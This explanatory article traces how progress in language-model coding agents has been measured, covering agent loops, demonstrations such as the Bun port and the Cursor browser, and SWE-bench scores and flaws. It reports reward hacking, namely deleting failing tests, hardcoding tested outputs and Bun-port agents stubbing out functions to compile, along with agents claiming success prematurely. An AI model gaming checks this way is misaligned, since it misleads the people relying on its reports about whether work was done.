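# How progress in autonomous coding by language models has been tracked since 2022

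## What a coding agent is and how its progress can be measured

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can read files, write code, run it and react to the results. Language models learn to continue text by training on very large collections of it, and they learn to write programs because much public text is source code. In 2021 the best-known systems completed a line or a function while a programmer typed. Five years later, agents work alone on software tasks that take skilled people hours or days. Researchers, companies and forecasters have tracked this change with several kinds of evidence, most of which relies on tests that grade the code, the time people need for the same work, and growth rates read from charts.

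### Code completion in 2021 and 2022

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's Codex, a GPT model further trained on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub, the code-hosting site. OpenAI later reused the name for an agent. Another version of the Codex model powered Copilot, which GitHub (2021) launched as a preview in June 2021 and opened to all developers a year later. Copilot worked inside the programmer's editor and suggested "whole lines or entire functions".

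The programmer wrote a comment or the first line of a function, the model returned one block of code, and the programmer ran it to see whether it worked. GitHub warned on its *Technical Preview* page that Copilot did not test its own suggestions, so the code might not run, and that it cut off files longer than a few hundred lines. GitHub had also blanked out the bodies of well-tested Python functions and asked Copilot to fill them in. Copilot got 43% right on the first attempt and 57% when allowed ten attempts.

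Chen and colleagues built HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten programming problems. Each problem has a short description of a function and, on average, 7.7 unit tests, which are small programs that call the function and check the answer. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems in one attempt, while GPT-3, the general model that came before it, solved none. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex produced at least one correct solution for 70.2%. Codex could therefore often write a correct program when given many attempts, but something else had to run the tests to identify it. Each attempt also started from scratch, without using the errors from earlier ones.

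### The agent loop on one small bug

A coding agent runs the commands a model requests and feeds the results back to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's present-day Codex does this. Software sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model replies with a final message.

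Take an invented online shop that promises a discount on orders of 100 euros or more.

1. The agent reads the bug report: a customer spent exactly 100 euros and got no discount.
2. It searches the project for the word "discount" and finds a file that calculates prices.
3. It opens the file and finds the condition `total > 100`, which leaves out an order of exactly 100.
4. It changes the condition to `total >= 100`.
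5. It runs the project's tests. One fails, because the invoice still shows the full price.
6. It reads the error message, which points to a second file, finds a copy of the old condition there and corrects that too.
7. It runs the tests again. They all pass, and it ends the loop with a message about what it changed.

The 2021 version of Codex could have written the edit in step 4 if a programmer had found the file and put the cursor in the right place. It could not have reached step 6 because it never saw the failing test. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) shows a similar run in three steps: open a file, correct a comparison, run the tests. Longer runs follow the same pattern. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) found that their agent usually began by reproducing the bug or searching for its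 location, and from about the fifth step mostly alternated between editing and running code.

The prompt grows with every step, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls for a single request, so the software replaces the history with a shorter version when it gets too long. On a long task, the agent therefore works partly from a condensed record of its earlier steps.

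### Why errors add up, and what repair is worth

As early as 2021, Chen and colleagues found that Codex did worse on longer tasks. When they chained simple instructions such as "convert the string to lowercase", each added instruction cut its pass rate by a factor of roughly two to three.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the arithmetic for a simplified case. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the task, it gets t steps right with probability p^t. At 99% per step, a task of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time. Turned round, the formula gives the number of steps H at which success falls to a chosen level s: H = ln(s) / ln(p). For s = 50% the results are:

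| Accuracy per step | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

Raising an agent's per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% lets it complete tasks ten times as long, though a test of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points.

Real agents don't meet the formula's two assumptions, that accuracy stays constant and that errors are final. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to look up a word each turn and add its number to a running total. The best model in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, was nearly perfect on the first step, but its accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, models made more mistakes later. Models that reason in writing before they answer were largely unaffected, and one of them, GPT-5, carried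 out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

Fixing errors affects how many steps an agent can complete just as much. If each step is correct with probability p and the agent catches and fixes a share r of its errors, a share (1 − p)(1 − r) of its steps leave an unfixed error. With p at 99% and r at 90%, that is one step in a thousand. The 50% point, where the agent has an even chance of having left no unfixed errors, then moves from 69 steps to 693, the same as if the model had made a tenth as many errors. Coding is unusually well suited to this because a failing test often exposes an error within seconds.

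Early agents were poor at recovering from their mistakes. In the runs that Yang and colleagues recorded with GPT-4 Turbo, an attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failed edit the chance dropped to 57.2%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a study from METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, compared failed runs of GPT-4 with those of o1, a later OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. GPT-4 had repeated actions that had already failed in 12 of 31 runs, and o1 in 2 of 32. However, o1 gave up too early more often, in 16 runs against GPT-4's 8. The samples are small, and o1's failures came from harder tasks.

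Agents do not always act on evidence of an error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, most of them on research questions rather than code. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. A language model annotated the runs, and because the sample includes only failures, it cannot show how often agents recover from errors.

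It is still unclear whether the risk of failure rises or falls as a task goes on. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that the risk is constant for every minute of human work, but in 2026 he switched to a declining risk. Zhao shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that success rates on tasks of different lengths are not enough to settle the question, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve as a declining risk. Repeated runs of the same task provide better evidence. In METR's first task set, they are evidence against a constant or declining risk for five leading models, but only under assumptions that Zhao concedes cannot be verified from the data.

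### What the scaffold adds

Engineers call the software around the model a scaffold, or harness. It supplies the instructions and tools, runs the commands and manages the history. *SWE-MILE* (2026) surveys scaffold designs, which differ a good deal. SWE-agent has commands for searching, viewing and editing files, while mini-SWE-agent offers only a shell, or text command line. Agentless replaces the open-ended loop with a fixed sequence in which the model locates the fault, repairs it and validates the repair.

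Yang and colleagues measured how much this matters by testing GPT-4 Turbo in three set-ups on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from Python projects.

| Set-up around GPT-4 Turbo | Tasks solved | Average cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| No loop: a search program picks the files, the model writes one fix | 2.67% | $0.13 |
| Loop with a plain shell | 11.00% | $1.46 |
| Loop with SWE-agent's tools | 18.00% | $1.67 |

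Small changes to SWE-agent's tools affected its score. SWE-agent showed the model 100 lines of a file at a time, and showing it the whole file instead lowered the score from 18.0% to 12.7%. A search tool that presented results one by one did worse than no search tool (12.0% against 15.7%), because the model tended to page through every result until it ran out of budget or space in its context window. Removing the automatic check that rejected edits with syntax errors lowered the score from 18.0% to 15.0%.

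All of these runs used the same model, so a score measures a model and a scaffold together. Kwa and colleagues therefore define the agent as the combination of the two. When a new model in a new scaffold beats an old pair, the two scores alone do not show how much of the gain came from the model. GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, and the gap between scaffolds may be different for its successors.

### Grading the work

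Very different programs can do the same job, so comparing code with a reference solution is a bad way to grade it. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often resembled the reference text more closely than correct ones did. Most coding benchmarks run the code instead. The agent works on a copy of the project and submits its changes, and the evaluator runs tests that were hidden from the agent. The pass rate is the share of tasks on which the agent's changes pass the tests. Some publications also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. This chance never falls as k increases, so one agent's pass@10 isn't directly comparable with another's pass@1.

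Tests check only what their writers thought of, and an agent can sometimes pass them without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In the shop example, the agent could delete the failing invoice test, or write code that returns the right price only for the order in the test. Hidden tests make both tricks harder because the evaluator runs its own copy of the tests and the agent does not know which order they use. Hidden tests do not help if the agent finds them or the official solution on the machine.

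A benchmark also becomes less useful as models improve. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval in 2021, and in 2024 Yang and colleagues cited a method that solved 94.4%. At that point the test is close to saturation, meaning that the best models solve nearly every solvable problem and their scores no longer distinguish them. Scores can then level off even if models are still improving. Kwa and colleagues observe that individual benchmarks are saturating faster and faster.

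### Human time, uncertainty and growth

Pass rates from different benchmarks can't be compared directly, because an agent that passes 30% of hard tasks may be more capable than one that passes 60% of easy ones. Kwa and colleagues therefore use the time tasks take humans as a common scale. They collected more than 800 timed attempts by skilled professionals, totaling 2,529 hours. Picking out a shell script from four file names takes about 3 seconds, writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a financial simulation with custom graphics-chip code takes 8 hours. METR fits a curve to an agent's successes and failures on such tasks to estimate its time horizon. This is the length of task the agent is predicted to complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where length means the time a human takes, not the time the agent runs.

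All these figures come from limited samples. SWE-agent's 18% means it solved 54 of 300 tasks, and another 300 tasks of the same kind would have given a somewhat different count. A 95% confidence interval describes this sampling variation. If researchers repeated the sampling many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For 54 out of 300, the standard formula gives an interval of roughly 14% to 22%. The interval does not account for faulty tests or tasks unlike real work, which can also make the figure misleading.

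Horizons also vary widely. Kwa and colleagues estimate 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from 2025, which is 3,300 times as long. On a chart with a linear scale, almost every earlier model would appear near the bottom. A logarithmic scale gives every doubling the same height, so steady doubling appears as a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time.

To turn a doubling time of D days into growth per year, count the doublings that fit into a year, 365/D, and raise 2 to that power:

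growth per year = 2^(365/D)

Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025, or 1.76 doublings a year, so the horizon grew by a factor of about 3.4 each year. Their 95% interval of 166 to 240 days corresponds to yearly growth factors of 4.6 to 2.9. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor, so a doubling time of 103.5 days would give a factor of about 11.5. Estimates of the doubling time that differ by a few months therefore lead to very different forecasts of agents' horizons in three years.

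### The kinds of evidence

- **Demonstrations:** can an agent do this at all, at least once, under conditions its makers chose?
- **Benchmarks scored by tests:** what share of a fixed set of tasks does it pass?
- **Task time horizons:** how long are the tasks it can complete, in human time, and how fast is that length growing?
- **Comparisons with human developers:** does the agent, or a person using it, work faster, better or more cheaply than a person alone?
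- **Records of real work:** how much do agents do inside companies, and what do people still do?
- **Forecasts checked against outcomes:** did progress come sooner or later than informed people expected?

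## Demonstrations of agents building software, 2022 to 2026

A demonstration is a run that its builders chose to publish, often without saying how many other runs they tried. It can show that an agent can do something at least once. How much more it shows depends on who chose the task, what already existed (such as a specification or test suite), how much people helped, what the run cost and who checked the result.

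### The first loops, 2022 and 2023

*ReAct* (2022) introduced an early and influential version of the agent loop, in which a model writes down a thought, picks an action, reads the result and writes another thought. Earlier methods had a model either reason in writing or choose actions. Formally, ReAct expands the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is language, so writing a thought counts as an action. The model learns the pattern from a few worked examples in its prompt, which people made by typing their thoughts above each action.

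The method worked, but people disagree about why. *ReAct* credited the mix of reasoning and acting. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tested variations of the prompts on AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, and attributed the success to worked examples that closely resembled the task. Even trivial changes to the examples, such as substituting synonyms, affected the results. If that explanation is right, success on one task is weak evidence that the method will work on a task for which nobody has a similar example.

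In March 2023 the developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, an open-source program that took a goal from the user and prompted GPT-4 in a loop to set its own sub-goals and choose the next step. Users soon found that many runs stalled, with the model repeating steps or splitting the goal into new sub-tasks without finishing any, while the bill for GPT-4 grew. Open-ended goals came with no equivalent of a software test, so the program relied on the model's own assessments of its progress, which were poor. METR later found that GPT-4 often repeated failed actions, which is consistent with what those users saw.

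METR itself ran a more systematic trial that year. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, built four simple agents and gave them 12 tasks related to whether an agent could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles. The tasks, listed in *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), ranged from searching a file system for a password to setting up GPT-J, an open language model, and increasing the amount of text that another model, LLaMA, could take in. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on the others. Twelve tasks make a small sample, but the evaluators chose them and also reported the failures, which is rare in launch videos. Kinniment and colleagues warned that the result couldn't rule out success by the next generation of models, and that further training might produce much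 better agents from the existing ones.

### Devin and the 30-hour run

Cognition, a start-up, introduced Devin in March 2024 as the first AI software engineer. It published a SWE-bench score and videos, one of which it said showed Devin doing a paid job from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. In April, Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, compared the video with the job posting and the public code. The client had asked for instructions for running an existing computer-vision model on a cloud server, but Devin had not provided them. Some of the errors Devin fixed on screen were in files it had written itself.

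Devin did write, run and debug code in a loop, which was new to most viewers. But Cognition had picked the job, written the prompt and edited the video. Brown could check the claim only because the job posting and the code were public.

When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it said the model had kept working on complex tasks for more than 30 hours. The Verge reported that in one such run the model built a chat application similar to Slack, in about 11,000 lines of code. This claim is harder to check because the launch announcement gave no prompt, cost or code for that run. The 30 hours is how long the model ran, not how long the work would take a skilled person, so it is not a time horizon.

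### Three projects by many agents, 2026

In 2026 three builders described, in far more detail, projects in which many agents worked on one program at the same time.

The first demonstration to achieve its goal was a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can execute. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one for C. The compiler can build several databases, the game Doom, and the Linux kernel for three processor families, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

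Cursor, which sells a code editor built around language models, had tried to build a web browser with agents a few weeks earlier. Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents had written over a million lines of code in close to a week. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, an interview by Willison (2026), Lin said the number of agents peaked at about 2,000.

In the third project, Sumner (2026) had agents translate an existing program, Bun, entirely from Zig to Rust, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Bun, which he created, is widely used to run JavaScript outside a browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, he explains that he was tired of memory errors that Zig leaves programmers to prevent and that Rust's compiler mostly rejects.

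| | C compiler | Browser | Bun port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Two weeks | Close to a week | 11 days |
| Agents at once | 16 | About 2,000 at peak | About 64 at peak |
| Size | 100,000 lines | Over 1 million lines | 535,496 lines of Zig |
| Builder's stated cost | Just under $20,000 | Trillions of tokens, no price | About $165,000 |

All three builders chose their own task and had a commercial interest in the outcome. Carlini and Sumner work at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes the models they used. Lin works at Cursor.

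### What the agents started with

The description "from scratch" fits the compiler best. The agents had no internet access and used only Rust's standard library, but they had test suites written by other people and could compare their compiler with GCC, a mature open-source C compiler.

When the 16 agents reached the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then had GCC compile a random majority of the kernel's files and the new compiler compile the rest. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was in the files the new compiler had built, and swapping more of them back to GCC narrowed it down. This let each agent work on a different bug. The finished compiler still relies on GCC for the 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86 processors, because its own version came to over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32.

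The browser agents had the official web standards in their project folder, and early on they compared screenshots of their pages with reference images. They also used other people's code. When Willison asked about Taffy, a library that handles part of page layout, Lin replied that the agents should perhaps have written such parts themselves. The agents also added QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, as a stopgap while other agents worked on a new one. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin blames his instructions for the use of outside libraries and says that a later run with a list of forbidden libraries corrected it.

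Even a project with no borrowed files isn't quite from scratch, since models train on public source code, which includes compilers and browsers.

### How much people helped

People wrote little of the code in these three projects, but they shaped all of them. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the environment the agents worked in. Late in the project, the agents kept breaking old features when they added new ones, so he set up automatic checks that prevented this. He also came up with the technique that used GCC.

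Once a run had started, Lin could only stop it, but between runs he changed the instructions and the scaffold. He first used a single agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, which lost track of the work and declared success far too early. Next he tried agents of equal rank that claimed tasks in one shared file. They failed to release their claims and avoided the hard problems, and 20 of them got through about as much work as one to three. He finally succeeded with a hierarchy in which planners divide up the work and workers each finish one task without context about the larger project. Carlini's 16 agents had no hierarchy and claimed tasks in separate small files, so the single shared file may have contributed as much to the failure of Lin's second attempt as equal rank did.

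Sumner supervised more closely than either of them. Before the translation began, he spent about three hours deciding with Claude how Zig patterns should be written in Rust, and he tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. One agent wrote each piece of code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. He ran about 50 such workflows and watched them for most of the 11 days.

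Two minutes into the full run, agents were undoing each other's work with commands that reset the shared files, so Sumner banned those commands. Later, when their task was to get the code to compile, agents replaced the functions that didn't compile with empty stand-ins, a mild form of reward hacking. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the behaviour stopped within hours. Nobody knows how the port would have gone without him, so it shouldn't be counted as 11 days of unattended work.

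### What the projects cost

The compiler cost about 20 cents a line, and the Bun port about 31 cents per line of the original program, at Anthropic's list prices. Neither figure includes the builder's time or the years other people had spent on the tests.

Sumner's informed guess is that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the port by hand. He adds that his team would never have spent a year on it and would realistically have kept fixing bugs one at a time.

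The only figure available for the browser is an outside estimate. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) estimates that building it used 10 to 20 trillion tokens, which would have cost several million dollars at list prices. If that is right, the browser cost more than a hundred times as much as the compiler.

### What outside programmers found

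Two days after Cursor's announcement, a pseudonymous programmer tried to compile the browser. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported 34 errors and found no version that compiled cleanly among the last 100 saved. The post proposed that any browser someone claims to have built should at least compile and display a trivial page.

Cursor's project met that standard within days. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) got a working window on 19 January, after build instructions appeared. Google's home page was legible, but a huge plus sign appeared near the search button. JavaScript didn't work because one agent had disabled it while others were still writing the engine.

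Lin later said the broken versions were a deliberate choice. When he required every change to be correct, one small error could hold up the whole system while many agents tried to fix it. He therefore tolerated a low, steady rate of errors, and he recommends a clean-up pass before release. This is a reasonable way to run hundreds of agents, but Cursor seems to have published the code before anyone had cleaned it up.

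Specialists who read the code were harsher. Gregory Terzian, whom R&D World identifies as a maintainer of the browser engine Servo, criticized the browser's rendering loop on Hacker News, posting as polyglotfacto. According to a comment in the code, the web standard treats drawing a frame differently from normal tasks, but the standard defines it as a normal task with the same follow-up steps. The agents misread the standard even though they had it in their folder, and Terzian concludes that human experts have to design the architecture. Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer, said in The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale* that it was impressive the browser worked at all, but that Servo and another independent browser, Ladybird, do much more with about a million lines each.

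Software Improvement Group, which sells code analysis, rated the browser 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of the systems it assesses, and estimated that changes would take about four times as long as in a good codebase. Its estimate that the code equals 110 person-years of work may be too high, because it may include work the agents copied. The company cites over 3 million lines, and R&D World reached 3.16 million only by counting third-party code, test files and generated documentation.

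embedding-shapes then made a browser too, to show how little the swarm had been needed. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, describes the result: one person directing one agent for three days, 20,000 lines, no outside Rust libraries, and pages that display properly. It does less than a full browser, but so does Cursor's. The number of lines or agents is a poor guide to what a project achieved.

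The compiler fared better. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler toolkit LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026). Carlini himself had reported that the compiler fails on some projects and that the programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off.

For Bun, the outside evidence comes mostly from people running it. Prisma, a database company, tested the port and found that it fixed memory leaks and connection failures Prisma had run into before. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has used the new Bun since June. In July, Willison (2026) searched the copy on his own computer and found the names of 563 Rust files in it. Such wide use is a stronger check than any of the others, because software on so many machines gets used in ways its builder never thought to test. It did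 turn up faults. Sumner reports 19 known regressions (things that worked before the port and broke after it), all since fixed.

### Why a port with a full test suite is a favourable task

In a port, the existing program already shows what the new one should do, whereas most software projects begin with people who are unsure exactly what they want. Agents porting Bun could check the Zig code to see how it should behave, and the hard design decisions had been made years earlier. Sumner avoided reopening those decisions by asking for a nearly line-by-line translation and leaving improvements for later.

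The tests were just as important. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and run Bun from outside, so they work whether Bun itself is written in Zig or Rust. On Linux there are 60,624 tests, which make almost 1.4 million separate checks. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the translation itself at about two days, after which none of the code worked. The remaining time went to fixing about 16,000 compiler errors and then failing tests. Each error was a small task with a clear end point, and dozens of agents could each take one. In the two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

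Based on the repair calculation in the previous section, if better tests let an agent fix 99% of its errors instead of 90%, it can take about ten times as many steps with the same model and still have a 50% chance of leaving no errors unfixed.

Two mistakes got past even this test suite, as well as two reviewing agents. The first arose because Zig runs the code inside an assertion in every build, while Rust removes debug assertions, including the code inside them, from release builds. One of these assertions contained code the program needed, so page reloading worked in the development version but broke in the release version. In the second, an agent had left a placeholder limit of 64 where the original used numbers in the thousands, and large projects exceeded it. A project with ordinary tests would presumably have missed many more mistakes.

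Cursor tried a similar conversion on its own product, moving it from one user-interface framework to another. The conversion took over three weeks and passed the automatic checks, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review. Terzian's complaint about the browser concerns the opposite kind of task, where somebody has to interpret a specification and choose a design, and no test shows whether the choice was good.

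### One success and the success rate

An agent that succeeds on 5% of its attempts can still succeed on the first, so one published success is weak evidence of how often it would succeed again. The evidence is weaker still because readers hear about the successes and not the failures. If 20 teams each try a project that works one time in ten, the chance that at least one has a success to publish is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

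Carlini has set the whole Claude 4 series the same task of writing a compiler. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working one. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, produced one that could compile Linux. Because the task stayed the same, the order of these results is evidence of progress, although some of the gain may come from the scaffold if he improved that too. He reports only one outcome for each stage, so the results don't give a success rate. By his account, the last compiler was close to the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do. He tried hard to fix its remaining faults, but new fixes kept breaking things that had worked.

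## Coding benchmarks scored by automatic tests

A benchmark is a fixed list of tasks, so its score counts the failures that a demonstration leaves out. HumanEval, OpenAI's 164 short Python problems from 2021, set the pattern for code. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on much of GitHub, which already held solutions to many published exercises. They also worked out how to estimate pass@k without bias. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them pass, then

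pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random all fail. A model that passes 10 times in 200 has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@10 of about 41%. The benchmark's score is the average over all problems.

Each HumanEval task is to write one function from a full description. In a real program, much of the work of fixing a bug is finding it, so later benchmarks used tasks from real projects.

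### From a GitHub issue to a task

On GitHub, people report bugs and request features in "issues". A programmer proposes a fix in a "pull request", and the project's maintainers merge it if they accept it. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned issues and their fixes into tasks. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and discarded any fix that didn't make at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks.

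The agent receives the text of the issue and the project as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. The evaluator then runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the agent solved the problem. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after, so they check whether the agent broke anything else. The task counts as solved only if every test passes.

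OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The fail-to-pass test calls `kernS` on the same text and checks that it returns the right expression, so any repair that works will pass.

The average project has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, while the average human fix changes 33 lines. Half of the tasks have at least 51 pass-to-pass tests. Because a program does nearly all of the selection, Jimenez and colleagues could add new tasks with little manual work, including issues more recent than a model's training data. The tests are a weakness because the original programmers wrote them to check their own fix, not somebody else's.

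### The scores, 2023 to 2026

Claude 2, the best model in the first round, solved 1.96% of the tasks. A search program picked files that shared words with the issue, and the model read them and wrote one set of changes without running anything, so it wasn't working as an agent. In almost half of the tasks, a search limited to 27,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write text) missed every file that needed editing. More than half of Claude 2's changes were in a form that the software couldn't apply to the project.

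Jimenez and colleagues then gave Claude 2 the files that needed editing, and its score rose to 4.8%. When they showed it only the code around the lines to change, its score rose to 5.9%. In the original set-up, Claude 3 Opus, a better model, solved only 3.79%. Claude 2's original score of 1.96% was therefore low because the set-up was poor as well as because the model was weak, and part of the later rise in scores came from better set-ups.

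| Date | System | Version of SWE-bench | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2, no loop | Original | 1.96% |
| March 2024 | Devin | Original | 13.86% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o with Agentless | Original | 16% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o, best scaffold | Verified | 33.2% |
| About August 2025 | Best published score | Verified | 74.9% |
| February 2026 | Best published score | Verified | 80.9% |
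| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Verified | 93.9% |

The Devin figure comes from its maker, in Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report*.

The doubling in August 2024 did not come from a change in the model. OpenAI suspected that many of the original tasks were impossible and gave an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. According to the issue, the library ignores a setting called `copy`. The hidden test passes only if the new code prints a specific two-sentence warning that the setting is out of date. The programmers agreed on that wording later, in a discussion the agent never sees.

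OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team then built SWE-bench Verified from 500 of the remaining tasks. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on Verified, up from 16% on the original benchmark. Part of the gain came from an easier mix of tasks. By the developers' estimates, fewer than 10% of the Verified tasks take more than an hour, compared with about 22% of the original tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening removed impossible tasks.

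Scores on Verified aren't strictly comparable either. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, notes on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that 16 of the 500 tasks don't run reliably on its machines, and that OpenAI left out 23 tasks for GPT-5. When Epoch upgraded its scaffold in February 2026 and tested key models again, their scores improved significantly. By default, the SWE-bench team now shows a ranking in which every model runs in the same simple scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. That makes the models easier to compare, though a model might score higher in its own company's scaffold.

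Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), a yearly survey from the university's AI institute, reports that performance rose from 60% to near 100% in a single year. That is hard to reconcile with a best score of 80.9% in February 2026. Claw Times, a news site, gives the figure as near 100% "of the human baseline", which would be a different measure and might explain the discrepancy.

Claude Mythos's 93.9% is a raw score. A commenter on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a discussion thread about Anthropic's documentation for the model, compares it with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. Anthropic ran the tests itself, and according to R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026), nobody had independently verified its figures.

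### How high an honest score can go

The best score on Verified rose only six percentage points in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting further gains. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

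They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. The most common fault, found in 35.5%, was a test that accepts only one way of writing the fix. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a correct fix with a differently named function crashes the tests. In another 18.8%, the tests check behaviour that the description leaves out. For example, one SymPy pull request fixed three issues, and the benchmark describes only one of them but tests all three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

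The audit implies a rough ceiling of 83.6%. It found 82 flawed tasks (59.4% of 138), which leaves 418 sound tasks out of 500. An agent would reach the ceiling if it solved every sound task but never guessed a hidden detail in the flawed ones.

This is an estimate, not a hard limit, because OpenAI calls the faulty tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", and an agent can sometimes guess a function name. However, 59.4% is OpenAI's lower bound on the share of audited tasks that are faulty. The other 362 tasks must be passable, since o3 solved them consistently, but the audit didn't check whether their tests accept wrong solutions. The 59.4% figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that models failed, and those are more likely to have unfair tests.

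Even so, at least 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the set, are faulty, which is well above earlier estimates. Epoch AI had been confident that the share was between 5% and 10%, because maintainers had merged every fix and three people had screened every task. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Scores plateaued in early 2026 close to the benchmark's ceiling of about 83.6%. The best model's score of 80.9% is about 404 tasks, some 14 fewer than it could fairly be expected to solve. The benchmark was saturated, so the slow rise in scores was a poor measure of how fast models were improving.

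The ceiling also makes Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% hard to interpret. That score is about 469 tasks, so the model must have passed at least 51 of the 82 faulty ones, even if it solved every sound task. Some of those passes may be due to skilled guessing or to contamination, meaning that the model saw the tasks or their solutions in training.

OpenAI first found signs of contamination in its own model, GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One task, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

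OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns, trying to draw out details they could know only from training. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than the task's number, reproduced the exact text pattern that a fix had changed. GPT-5 could see the solutions, so a second model checked that it hadn't given too much away. The result shows that contamination exists but not how many points it adds, because OpenAI doesn't give the share of tasks that each model had memorized. Jimenez and colleagues had looked for contamination in 2023 by comparing issues from before and after that year. Most models did about equally well on both, but GPT-4 solved 1.96% of the older issues and none of the newer ones. However, they had tested GPT-4 on only a quarter of the tasks.

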